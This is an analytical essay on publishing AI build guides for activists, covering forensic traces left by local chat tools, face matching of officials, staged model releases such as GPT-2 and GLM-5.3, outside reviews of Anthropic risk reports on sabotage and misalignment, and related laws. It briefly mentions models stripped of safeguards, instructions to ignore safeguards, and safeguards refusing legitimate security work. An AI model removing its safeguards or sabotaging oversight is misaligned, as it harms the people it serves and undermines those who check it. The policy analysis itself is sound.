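LM Studio also stores text from documents that people load into it, and this text can remain after they delete the originals. HRF recommends LM Studio and Ollama to activists for using AI privately. This advice is sound for keeping data from AI companies, but a beginner could easily think that "private" also means safe from a police search. Of the three programs, the easiest for a beginner left the fullest record. Readers who depend on a build guide are also the least likely to know about such records, so the guide should include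 a warning.

The study has limits that matter for activists. Murtuza assumed that investigators had the computer and legal authority to copy it, and that the owner had not encrypted the whole disk, so the results do not show what investigators could get from an encrypted machine. The programs date from August 2025, and newer versions may store different things. The study also does not show that a local system is worse than a hosted one when police seize a laptop, since anyone who can open a user's account with a hosted chatbot can often read the old conversations there.

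How much protection an activist gets therefore depends on where they are and who is after them. Win Ko Ko Aung lives in exile, so Myanmar's police would find it easier to ask a company for his prompts than to take his computer. For an activist still in the country, a raid may be the greater danger. But exile doesn't protect against hackers. HRF (2026) reported in February on an AI-driven hacking campaign against Iranians who had documented the killing of protesters. Hackers who take control of a computer may be able to read the same stored conversations that a police examiner could.

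These records can also help victims of misuse. Murtuza's scenarios include suspects who use local models to write fraudulent emails or process stolen documents. Police might also recover a stalker's planning conversations with a local assistant. But someone first has to report the crime and police have to find the computer, whereas the provider of a hosted model might notice the planning before the crime happens. Skilled offenders are also likely to leave less evidence than beginners.

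### Objections to the case for access

Some defenders of openness distrust the motives behind warnings about misuse. The French council describes the claim that only a few companies should have the most advanced AI as a strategy big technology firms use to justify more control and collect more of the revenue. Companies can profit from such warnings, but the warnings may still be correct and have to be judged on their merits. The council also lists the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton among those who distrust open-weight models, and his view is harder to attribute to a company's commercial interests.

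States and companies can read any guide a dissident can, and they have more money and staff to act on it. *Closing the Gap* (2025), a report from CANVAS, a centre that supports nonviolent activism, concluded that authoritarian regimes have a significant advantage in using AI, while activists often have outdated technology and get training late. If free designs mainly help whoever has the most resources, publishing them could widen this gap.

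Defenders can reply that those regimes do not need free designs. HRF describes a network of thousands of cameras in Nepal, many with face recognition, that monitors Tibetan refugees. Nepali police also use Chinese software to predict who will protest. A hobbyist's guide would add almost nothing to a system like this, but it might give activists something they could not build alone. This reply is convincing when applied to rich governments and those with rich allies, but less so for a small police force or a suspicious employer who cannot afford a commercial system and could follow a guide instead.

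Hosted providers can also refuse to serve a government. Bove reports that the US Department of Defense designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The developer of an open-weight model cannot refuse in this way. But a dissident who relies on a provider's refusals has to hope that the provider will keep refusing under pressure and that no competitor will take the work.

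A stalker can also follow a guide written for dissidents. Defenders might answer, as one of I-XRAY's builders did, that other people far outnumber misusers. But most readers may gain only some convenience, while one victim may have to leave home. The objection applies much more to face matching than to a private chat assistant. Such an assistant gives a stalker little that a search engine does not, unless it runs a model without safeguards.

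The owner of a chat assistant chooses to use it, but a neighbour who walks past a camera has not chosen to be filmed, and the guide's author cannot ask for consent from people they will never meet. Keeping the footage on the device protects the owner from a company but does not protect the neighbour. Defenders of such guides can point out that journalists do not need an official's consent to report misconduct, and that requiring it would let officials prevent scrutiny of themselves. That is a good argument for filming what an officer does on duty, but it doesn't cover the officer's children or a passer-by who happens to be in the picture.

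A wrong match also harms somebody who had no part in the dispute. Suppose, using invented numbers, that activists photograph 200 people in uniform and compare them with a gallery of official portraits. The gallery includes 150 of them, and the software names 135 correctly and 15 wrongly. If it always returns the nearest face, it also gives a wrong name to all 50 people who are not in the gallery. That makes 65 wrong names out of 200, nearly a third, and 50 of them occur because the person is missing from the gallery. More accurate face comparison would therefore help much less than a complete gallery or a way to reject poor matches.

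Defenders reply that a match is only a lead, which a lawyer or reporter can check against other evidence before anyone acts on it. Careful users will do this, but an author can only recommend such checks and cannot enforce them, and a reader who skips them rarely suffers for the mistake. Defenders sometimes add that police make the same errors and can arrest people because of them. This is a strong reason to restrict police use of face matching, but it does not lessen the harm to a stranger whom activists have named by mistake.

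### Two guides compared

These objections differ greatly in strength between a guide to running a private chat assistant on a laptop and a guide to building a tool that matches photographs of officials with their names. Someone could defend either guide as serving resistance.

| | Private chat assistant | Face matching of officials |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | Anyone with confidential questions, including dissidents | People who need to identify an official who has hidden their name, and their lawyers or reporters |
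| Who bears most of the risk | The owner, from stored conversations, bad answers or poor security | Officials and their families, strangers who resemble them, and anyone a reader decides to search for instead |
| Can those people protect themselves? | Usually, if the guide warns them | Hardly |
| A narrower release | A guide to an ordinary model with its safeguards, plus advice on securing the computer | A trusted group that runs the tool and checks each match |
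| What the narrower release gives up | Help with some legitimate requests that the model refuses | Privacy from the group, and safety if the government raids it |

The case for publishing the first guide is strong because its reader gets most of the benefit and bears most of the risk, which a few sentences about security can reduce. The danger to other people depends mainly on the model it recommends. Privacy and offline use do not require a model without safeguards, so an author can provide both by recommending an ordinary one. Some activists would still run into refusals like the one that annoyed White. Training a model for one subject, as he did, is a more limited remedy than removing its safeguards altogether, provided somebody tests whether it still refuses dangerous requests.

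The second guide is much harder to defend, because only the gallery limits the tool to officials, and a reader can replace it with photographs of a former partner. A finished search site with a fixed gallery, like Kyle McDonald's site for identifying Los Angeles police officers, is less useful to a stalker than a build guide, unless the stalker is after an officer or can copy and adapt the site's code. Offering a finished product usually adds to the risk of misuse, but here it may be safer for the general public than the instructions, though not for the officers, whom any visitor can look up.

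A legal aid group or a newspaper could serve much the same purpose by running the tool itself. It could take a photograph from someone with a complaint, check the match against other evidence and give the name only to the complainant's lawyer or an oversight body. It could also refuse requests to identify private people. The complainant would have to trust the organization with the photograph, but in a country with independent courts this arrangement would keep most of the benefit and remove much of the risk to strangers.

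Where courts are not independent, police could raid such a group and seize its records, and people might have no safe way to identify an abusive officer except a tool of their own. This is the best argument for publishing a guide to face matching. But wrong matches could also be most dangerous there, because a stranger wrongly named as a police officer in an armed conflict might become a target. A guide published for activists in Myanmar would be just as available to stalkers in countries where people can complain to a court. Its author could instead teach the method in person to groups they already know and trust. HRF's *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human Rights Defenders* describes Agent Camp, a face-to-face course HRF set up to teach human rights defenders to use AI assistants. In-person teaching reaches far fewer people than a web page, and a student could still pass the method on, but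 the teacher has some idea who is learning it.

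## Norms for releasing code, models and their documentation

Someone deciding how much of a face-matching guide to publish has mostly voluntary norms to follow. AI researchers began developing these norms around 2018 with research laboratories in mind, borrowing from computer security and biology. Hobbyists have to work out for themselves how much of the norms applies to them.

### GPT-2 and its replication

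*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) warned that AI would let more people carry out attacks, because it would do work that used to need human skill. It recommended that researchers let the risk of misuse influence what they work on, and alert the relevant people when they can foresee a harmful use. It was more tentative about publication, proposing only that the field explore ideas such as assessing risk before publishing in especially sensitive areas and controlling access through central licences.

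OpenAI tried something similar a year later with GPT-2, a model that wrote coherent paragraphs of text. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), it explained that it was holding back the larger versions because people might use them to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or post abuse automatically. It chose a *staged release*, publishing the model in steps with time between them to look for misuse. The smallest version, with 124 million parameters, came out in February 2019, and larger ones followed in May and August. OpenAI published the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November, but never the training data. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), OpenAI hoped the delays would allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

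In August, before OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2, two master's students at Brown University published a replica. According to *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, the two students had never worked on language models before. They adapted the published code of Grover, the fake-news model, and kept most of its settings. OpenAI had given few details of how it prepared its training text, so the students assembled their own from web pages linked on Reddit. On most tests, the replica predicted text about as well as the original. Training it took about $50,000 worth of computing, which Google provided.

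The students concluded that withholding GPT-2 did little good. They argued that if two beginners could copy it, so could many other people, and that language models were also the best tool for countering machine-written text. This goes further than their experiment supports, because they had the support of a university laboratory, free computing and somebody else's working code, and few spammers had all three. But once the students had posted the weights, spammers no longer needed those resources. The replica is therefore better evidence that one capable group can make everyone else's restraint ineffective than that anybody could have copied the model.

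OpenAI thought the delay had been useful. It wrote that it had found minimal evidence of misuse and had learned from its research partners, and that this made it more confident about publishing the larger versions. But people who misuse a model do not usually report it, and for most of the period the public had only the smaller versions. The months without visible harm could equally mean that the delay gave people time to prepare or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous. In 2024 Jack Clark, who had helped to announce the model, warned against using imagined future risks to justify present policy (quoted in Willison, 2024), though he still supported more systematic monitoring by governments.

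The decision to delay GPT-2's full release divided researchers. Zachary Lipton, a prominent critic, suggested that withholding the model was either futile or a way to create hype. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, traced such disagreements partly to different beliefs about how soon more dangerous systems would arrive. Somebody could think GPT-2 harmless and still support the delay as practice for later models. Much more capable models arrived within a few years, which strengthens the case for having practised but not the case that GPT-2 itself was dangerous.

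Whittlestone and Ovadya also noted that most researchers do not always publish complete, working systems, often for practical or commercial reasons. Researchers already choose what to release, when and to whom. They argued that an established process for making these choices would help stop laboratories from using the risk of misuse as an excuse for keeping their discoveries to themselves.

### Checklists and platform rules

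The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies, universities and campaign groups, turned some of these ideas into voluntary guidance. *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) recommended that researchers describe the possible harms of their work in the paper, that research managers look for such harms early in a project, and that conferences set up a separate review for risky papers. In 2023, the Partnership advised companies to begin with staged releases and restricted access for the most capable models.

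Conferences have more power, because researchers want their papers accepted. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires authors to fill in a checklist. The 2024 version included a question on whether the paper described safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse, such as language models, image generators and data copied from the web. Suggested safeguards included usage guidelines, restricted access and safety filters. Authors could answer "no" if they explained why, and the organisers acknowledged that effective safeguards are hard to provide. ICML, another large conference, began requiring a statement on a paper's impact in 2024, but gave authors a standard sentence to use if they saw nothing worth highlighting.

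These requirements make researchers think about misuse at least once, but reviewers don't read the checklist until the work is finished. By then the researchers may already have posted the paper and code online, and a conference that rejects the paper cannot take down the code.

In March 2021, the code-hosting platform GitHub removed a researcher's working exploit for Microsoft's email server software. Critics pointed out that Microsoft owns GitHub. The dispute led GitHub to rewrite its rules that June to allow dual-use code, which helps both attackers and security researchers, but it kept the right to restrict a particular copy during a widespread attack. It also encouraged, but did not require, owners of such projects to describe the possible harm and give a contact address. In 2024 it added a ban on projects designed for making sexual images of people without their consent.

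The exception for ongoing attacks works better for exploits than for camera code. Security companies can often see an attack on thousands of servers and trace the code it uses. But nobody at GitHub can see that a man has used matching code to follow one woman, so the exception would almost never apply there.

Hugging Face lets developers require users to share their contact details and, if the developer wishes, wait for approval before they can access a model. Hugging Face can also block a model itself, as it did in 2022 with GPT-4chan, which a YouTuber had trained on posts from a message board full of racist abuse. By then, people had downloaded the model more than 1,000 times. 10a Labs found models without safeguards and openly malicious applications on both platforms, which suggests that enforcement was light, though its counts do not show how much the platforms had removed.

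A stricter rule on one site can move the material to another. Civitai, a large marketplace for image models, banned all models of real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies. In July, 404 Media reported that users had put more than 5,000 of these models on Hugging Face. The ban may still have helped some victims, because a person who browses a marketplace may not look for the same model on another site.

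### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

The most prominent staged release of 2026 was much shorter than GPT-2's, although the model was far more capable. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it wrote, "We will release the weights in two weeks after launch," according to the technology company Noze. Axios reported that Z.ai wanted the time to test and strengthen its controls because the model was so good at exploiting software flaws. Selected security partners could use it in controlled environments. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

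Z.ai delayed only the release of GLM-5.3's weights. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, customers could already use the hosted model on subscriptions that started at $18 a month, though Z.ai could presumably monitor them and close their accounts. Before releasing the full model's weights, Z.ai also released those of a smaller relative, GLM-5.3 Flash, under a licence that allows almost any use. If Flash had much of the same hacking ability, the delay limited access to that ability less than it seemed to.

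| Model | What came first | What came later | Time between | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | The smallest version | The full version | Nine months | Two students published a replica |
| Stable Diffusion, an image model, 2022 | A hosted model | The weights | 12 days | Somebody leaked the weights before their planned release |
| GLM-5.3, 2026 | A hosted model | The weights | About two weeks | Altered copies appeared within days of the release |

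*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the source of the Stable Diffusion case, estimates that substantial research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. Two weeks is very short by that standard. It may be enough to find an obvious fault in the model's training, but not to learn how people will misuse it.

Z.ai presented the release as good for defenders and offered to scan open-source projects for flaws. By 18 August its public register listed 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, found by several organisations, with 1,097 of them rated critical or high. Only 53, about 2 per cent, were public. The rest were under embargo, which normally gives a program's developers time to repair a flaw before attackers hear of it. Two weeks is not much time for so many repairs. Noze cites an earlier project in which people had to sort through 759 crashes to confirm nine previously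 unknown flaws. After the weights came out, attackers could use the same model to search for flaws the developers had not yet fixed.

Who chooses the early partners also matters. In an ordinary staged release, testers may worry about losing access if they publish unflattering results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* therefore proposes a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access. Z.ai vetted its own partners, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. A board would cost money and take time, and a company under commercial pressure to release a model within two weeks has little reason to wait for one.

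### What model documentation leaves out

On GLM-5.3's download page, Z.ai reports the model's results on 16 benchmarks, with detailed settings that help others repeat the tests, including how long each coding test ran. It does not report there what the two weeks of safety testing found, so people deciding whether to build on the model cannot learn from the page which harmful requests the model refused or what Z.ai changed before the release. Many people had reason to want that information, since the page recorded 410,074 downloads in one month and linked to 37 compressed versions.

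Other developers have let an outside group examine evidence they will not publish. In autumn 2026 Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access to internal data so it could estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate, and that AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the increase.

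Readers cannot check how METR reached this conclusion. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. This makes the redactions a more serious problem, because another expert who saw the same evidence might reasonably have disagreed.

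Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A committee of Britain's House of Commons then asked for the full report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, describing the information as highly commercially sensitive but accepting that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), asked the same day for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne argued that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the material but did not prevent Anthropic from showing it to the committee.

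Anthropic's reason covers two aims. Keeping research methods secret is a safety measure if faster progress by rivals would make AI more dangerous, but it also protects Anthropic's lead. Outsiders cannot tell which aim decided any particular redaction, and Whittlestone and Ovadya wanted an established process to remove this kind of doubt. Byrne's request is a fair compromise because a parliamentary committee does not train AI models, so showing it the evidence would help rivals only if somebody leaked it.

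A report with no redactions can be as hard to check as one with many if it relies on unpublished evidence. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), an Anthropic risk report from February contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but relied substantially on private evidence such as internal tests and a survey about how the company used its models. Anthropic summarised this evidence but did not publish it.

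The terms of a review also affect how much readers can learn from it. Anthropic could have redacted any part of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) or stopped its publication. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But if a company uses such a veto to block a critical review, the public might never hear of it, so published reviews may be more favourable than reviews overall.

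Even with these limits, an outside reviewer can give readers a second opinion that the company's own documentation doesn't provide. METR (2026) read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, and commented on the redactions in the public version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. It also thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

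The AI researcher Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that such reviews can yet count as audits. An auditor checks a claim against a standard, but AI companies do not make standardised claims about risk, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might escape human control. Cotra argues that nobody can develop such standards while relying on judgments that others cannot inspect. By that argument, secrecy does harm even when the reviewers are right, because other researchers cannot learn from their reasoning.

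### Choices for the author of a build guide

None of these norms addresses a hobbyist who posts a build guide on a personal website. NeurIPS reviews research papers, METR reviews companies, and the Partnership on AI writes mostly for organisations. GitHub and Hugging Face apply their rules to hobbyists' uploads, but those rules mainly cover what the platforms will remove, not how to write a guide that does less harm. The closest thing to a reviewer may be the editor of a hobby magazine, who can ask an author to leave something out before thousands of people read it. Authors without an editor have to make that decision themselves.

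| Option | What it could mean for a home camera guide | Whom it could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Omit a layer | Describe a camera that detects people, with no face matching | Misusers who cannot add matching themselves |
| Delay | Let a few outside groups comment before publication | Nobody permanently |
| Gate access | Give the guide only to people the author knows or can check | Strangers, until somebody passes it on |
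| Set protective defaults | Delete footage after a few days and leave uncertain matches unnamed | Careless users more than deliberate misusers |
| Publish defences first | Tell groups that support stalking victims how to recognise the camera | Misusers whose victims can act on the advice |
| Restrict use by licence | Forbid tracking people without their consent | Businesses and others with a reputation to lose |

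Omitting a layer works best when the guide is complete without it. The ROOT Observer's guide produces a working security camera, so most readers have no reason to miss face matching. People are more likely to fill an obvious gap, as Brown graduate students did when they built a substitute for GPT-2's unreleased training data. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reports that their collection of text was the most downloaded of 20,000 open datasets on Hugging Face in early 2023, with about 1.2 million downloads in February. Gokaslan believes it became a standard because OpenAI never released the original. A face-matching program that filled a gap in a popular camera guide could spread similarly. Skilled builders may not need such a program, as the people who made glasses like I-XRAY showed.

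A delay is useful only if someone uses the time. Someone writing a camera guide has no repair to wait for, but could still give a group that supports stalking victims a few weeks to read the draft. The group might suggest a light that shows when the camera is recording, or explain why a particular feature would be dangerous in a shared home. No study has measured whether such advice prevents misuse, but asking for it takes little effort.

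Gated access works better for hosted models than for models that users download. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws, and can later withdraw access. Restrictions on downloaded models can fail quickly, even when a large company sets them. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and somebody posted them publicly about a week later.

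Restrictions also block people with legitimate uses. Axios reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach of its own systems after safeguards on leading US models stopped those models from helping. A hobbyist who screens access requests could also deter legitimate users, such as a woman who wants to understand a former partner's camera but doesn't want to give a stranger her name and reasons.

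Some evidence suggests that people leave defaults alone. SentinelLABS saw standard instructions to ignore safeguards on very few of the exposed AI servers it found. Defaults do not stop a person determined to change them, as the altered copies of GLM-5.3 show. But if a camera leaves uncertain matches unnamed by default, beginners who never open the settings could avoid many of the wrong matches described earlier. Defaults can also protect the owner, for example by keeping the camera unreachable from the internet until the owner sets a password.

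Publishing defences first is best supported in software security, where firms such as those in Mosk's study could repair the flaws they found. For face matching, authors can usually offer only advice, such as I-XRAY's instructions for removing one's pictures from search engines. The advice has to reach potential victims before the guide reaches stalkers, and a hobbyist's blog is a poor way to do that. A support organisation already knows some of the people at risk and could pass the advice on privately.

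An author can easily add licence terms that forbid harmful uses, but such terms are largely untested in court, and there is very little evidence that they change behaviour. Even Z.ai, which was worried enough about GLM-5.3 to delay it, put no restrictions on harmful use in the licence for Flash. Restrictions may influence a company that wants to sell the camera, because its lawyers will read the terms and its customers might object to a breach, but they are unlikely to affect someone who secretly builds a single copy at home.

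## Laws on publishing instructions and documenting models

An author who ignores the norms for build guides risks little more than criticism, but one who breaks a law can be fined or imprisoned. Some laws punish the publication of instructions, some restrict the use or export of a technology, and some require developers to document their models. Legislators wrote most of them with bombs, shops, arms exporters or large AI companies in mind, so applying them to a hobbyist involves some guesswork.

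### Laws that punish instructions

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003), teaching people how to make bombs is a US federal crime only if the teacher publishes the instructions intending that somebody use them for a federal crime of violence, or gives them to a person while knowing that this person intends such a crime. The maximum sentence is 20 years. The ban was still in force in April 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §842*, a copy of the statute.

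Someone who posts instructions online normally doesn't know any particular reader's plans, so prosecutors would usually have to prove that the author wanted the crime to happen. If a reader tells the author what he plans to blow up and the author answers his questions, prosecutors can instead prove that the author knew about the plan.

Congress argued over this law for years before passing it in 1999. Within hours of the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, someone had posted a recipe for a similar bomb. The Senate approved a ban that June, but critics raised free-speech objections, and one senator pointed out that explosives companies legitimately teach people to make their products. Before the ban became law, the Justice Department reported that such instructions were readily available, on the internet and elsewhere. It still recommended a law, because criminals were using the instructions and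 existing offences left gaps. Congress therefore did not accept that instructions are harmless just because people can find them elsewhere.

The offence covers only explosives, "destructive devices" and weapons of mass destruction, so it certainly doesn't cover instructions for a camera. A gun is generally a destructive device only if its barrel is more than half an inch wide, so the offence probably doesn't cover instructions for a voice-controlled rifle like the one sts_3d built either.

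The leading American ruling on a published manual is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1997. In 1993 a hired killer in Maryland murdered a woman, her disabled son and the boy's nurse, following advice in *Hit Man*, a mail-order guide to contract killing. The victims' families sued the publisher, Paladin, for helping the killer. Paladin asked the trial judge to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds. For the purposes of that request, it accepted that it had intended criminals to use the book and that the book had helped the killer.

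The appeals court sent the case to trial. It held that the First Amendment's protection of free speech does not cover a publisher who deliberately helps with murder. It also thought a jury could infer Paladin's intent from the book's content and marketing, even without the concession. But it cautioned that the First Amendment might bar liability for merely foreseeing that someone could misuse information. Paladin settled in 1999, so no jury decided whether it was liable.

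The Supreme Court has since made it harder to sue general suppliers. In 2023 it ruled that Twitter had not aided a terrorist attack merely by letting Islamic State use its service like anyone else. In 2025 it rejected Mexico's claim that American gun makers had aided traffickers. Both cases were decided under federal statutes and neither involved a manual, but they suggest that a supplier who offers the same thing to everyone is unlikely to count as an accomplice.

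In England and Wales, possessing guidance on sexually abusing children is an offence under section 69 of the Serious Crime Act 2015, even if the owner never planned to abuse anyone. People have a defence if they had a legitimate reason, or if they had not read the material and had no reason to suspect what it was. The offence did not originally cover guidance on making computer-generated images of abuse. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025, extends it to that guidance and creates a new offence of possessing or supplying an AI tool made or adapted to produce these images. General instructions for installing an image model would not break either rule.

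| Law | What it covers | What prosecutors or claimants must show about state of mind |
|---|---|---|
| US bomb-making law | Instructions for explosives and weapons of mass destruction | Intent that somebody commit a violent federal crime, or knowledge that the recipient plans one |
| *Rice v. Paladin* | A manual that helped a murderer | Intent to help criminals, which the publisher had conceded |
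| New Jersey's law on gun files (2018) | Giving digital files for printing a gun to residents who are not licensed manufacturers | No intent that anyone be hurt |
| Section 58 of Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 | Collecting information likely to be useful to a terrorist | No terrorist aim; the owner can offer a reasonable excuse |
| Section 69 of Britain's Serious Crime Act 2015 | Possessing guidance on sexually abusing children | No plan to abuse; the owner can offer a legitimate reason |

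Banning guidance on how to abuse children without requiring intent is easier to justify because hardly anyone has a good use for such guidance. A similar ban on camera guides would affect many householders. Requiring intent protects those householders and the people who write their guides, but it also protects a writer who doesn't care what readers do.

### When code counts as speech

American courts treat code as both a form of writing and a working tool. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government told him he needed an export licence. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court held that his source code was speech and that the licensing system was unconstitutional. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final ruling. The Sixth Circuit reached a similar view of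 source code in *Junger v. Daley* in 2000, and that decision still stands.

A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the Second Circuit agreed that code is speech but upheld an order barring a hacker magazine from posting a program that unlocked films on DVD. The court reasoned that the government may restrict what a program does, provided the restriction isn't aimed at the ideas the program expresses. The ruling didn't depend on whether the magazine wanted anyone to copy films illegally.

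On this reasoning, an explanation of how face matching works has stronger protection than an installer for face-matching software. Courts have said much less about model weights, which people can't read the way they read source code. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections anyway. In older film censorship cases, such protections meant a quick decision and a prompt hearing before a judge.

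### Laws on face recognition and on naming officers

Portland, Oregon, passed two bans on face recognition in September 2020. One bars city departments from using it, and the other bars companies and other private bodies from using it in places open to the public, such as shops and hotels. The New York Times reported that the council's vote was unanimous.

Both ordinances restrict use and do not mention publishing software, so Howell's worry about distributing his tool went beyond their wording. His caution was still reasonable, because a lawyer's answer at a council meeting does not bind a court, and a shop that installed his tool would have broken the ban with his help. A camera on a private porch is not in a place open to the public, so Portland's rules do little to protect a neighbour who walks past it.

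Illinois law comes closer to covering people who build AI systems at home. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires private entities, defined to include individuals, to give written notice and get a written release before collecting a scan of someone's face geometry. Victims can sue without proving further harm, for $1,000 if the violation was negligent or $5,000 if it was intentional or reckless.

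A hobbyist whose camera makes face templates of 20 neighbours without asking them could in theory owe $20,000 for negligence, or $100,000 for recklessness. Nearly all the well-known cases have been against companies, so it is uncertain how a court would treat a household camera. The guide's author collects no faces and would probably owe nothing. An author who also published a gallery of ready-made templates would take a much greater risk.

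The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, exempts purely personal or household activity. In 2014, the EU's top court read a similar exemption narrowly in a case about František Ryneš, a Czech man whose home camera had recorded two people suspected of breaking his window. The court ruled that the exemption did not apply because the camera also covered the public footpath and the house opposite. It did accept that data protection law could take into account Ryneš's good reasons for filming. A camera that also names people would be harder to defend, because the GDPR gives extra protection to biometric data used for identification.

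Other proposals would restrict naming officers. In June 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn introduced the Protecting Law Enforcement from Doxxing Act, which would make it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to publish a federal officer's name with intent to obstruct a criminal investigation or an immigration operation. Prosecutors would have to prove that intent, so naming an officer to file a complaint should remain legal, but an activist might not want to rely on a jury to decide what they intended.

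The VISIBLE Act, a rival proposal from Senators Alex Padilla and Cory Booker, would require immigration officers to display identification. If it worked, people would have less reason to use face matching on those officers. Neither bill would restrict a guide that doesn't name anyone.

### Export rules and published weights

US export rules restrict public posts less than private emails. The August 2026 version of *§ 734.7 Published* in the Code of Federal Regulations excludes most unclassified technology and software from the rules once anyone can get it and pass it on without restriction. Posting it on a public website is enough. A build guide, its source code and an open-weight model can all qualify.

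An author who restricts access as a precaution can lose this protection, because gated material may not count as published, especially if recipients must promise not to share it. This rarely matters for a camera guide, since ordinary camera software does not need a licence for most destinations. But for more sensitive technology, the law may make it easier to publish the material openly than to share it with one foreign researcher.

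Two kinds of published material remain under the export rules. The first is some encryption software, a remnant of the controls Bernstein disputed. The second is files for making a gun or its frame that are ready to load into a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool. The rules don't cover a published description of the same gun, so this exception depends on the form in which the information is published. There is no equivalent exception for an installer for face-matching software.

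The US government briefly planned to control model weights. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, issued a rule covering the weights of certain advanced closed models. *The Open Weight Paradox* explains that the rule applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and exempted models with already published weights. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that open-weight models were exempt from licensing because nobody can practically contain them after publication.

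The government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it in November 2026. The rescission also removed the export category for model weights, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). As a result, neither closed nor open weights had their own export category in December 2026.

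The government still used export law to shut off two hosted Anthropic models in June. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the Commerce Department relied on its authority to impose interim controls on emerging technologies and on a rule that lets it tell a particular company that a licence is required.

Both grounds were open to dispute. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that officials had long treated making software available for download abroad as an export. Letting foreigners use software on an American server was not an export if they could not download it or receive any of its code.

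An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog also doubted that access to a model should count as an export. One argument for counting it is that users can train a new model on the old one's answers. But the rules do not treat showing a foreigner a program's machine-readable code as an export to that person's country, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The government lifted the controls before anyone had settled the question.

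If the concern is misuse, it is odd that the government used export law against hosted models, which their provider could still control, while an open-weight model on a public website lies outside the rules. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that the administration's voluntary safety review has the same gap, since it apparently leaves out open-weight models.

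Officials may be moving towards tighter limits. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported in July that the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on a trade blacklist, and that China was apparently considering its own export restrictions, including on open-weight models. Such restrictions could stop a company like Z.ai from releasing the weights of its next model.

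Khawam argues that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right points. The November rule tries to do this by restricting the computing power that foreign data centres supply to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. Such limits could slow the training of the next large model, but they would not affect somebody installing an existing one at home.

A model can also produce new technical information after its release. An analysis in Just Security argues that frontier models can probably generate export-controlled information. Lawmakers designed export rules for known parties exchanging fixed documents. A user running a model locally can generate such information without sending or receiving anything, so officials have no transfer to license.

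### Duties to document models

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to write technical documentation for regulators and to give information about the models to companies that build on them. Providers must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Act gave the European Commission power to enforce them from August 2026.

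Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model freely. A licence for research or non-commercial use only does not qualify. The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, whether or not the weights are open.

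The exemption makes sense for small developers who give their work away and cannot afford a compliance department. But it also lets developers of smaller open-weight models legally omit which safety tests they ran and what the results were, and users cannot learn this from the weights. Z.ai left the same information off GLM-5.3's download page.

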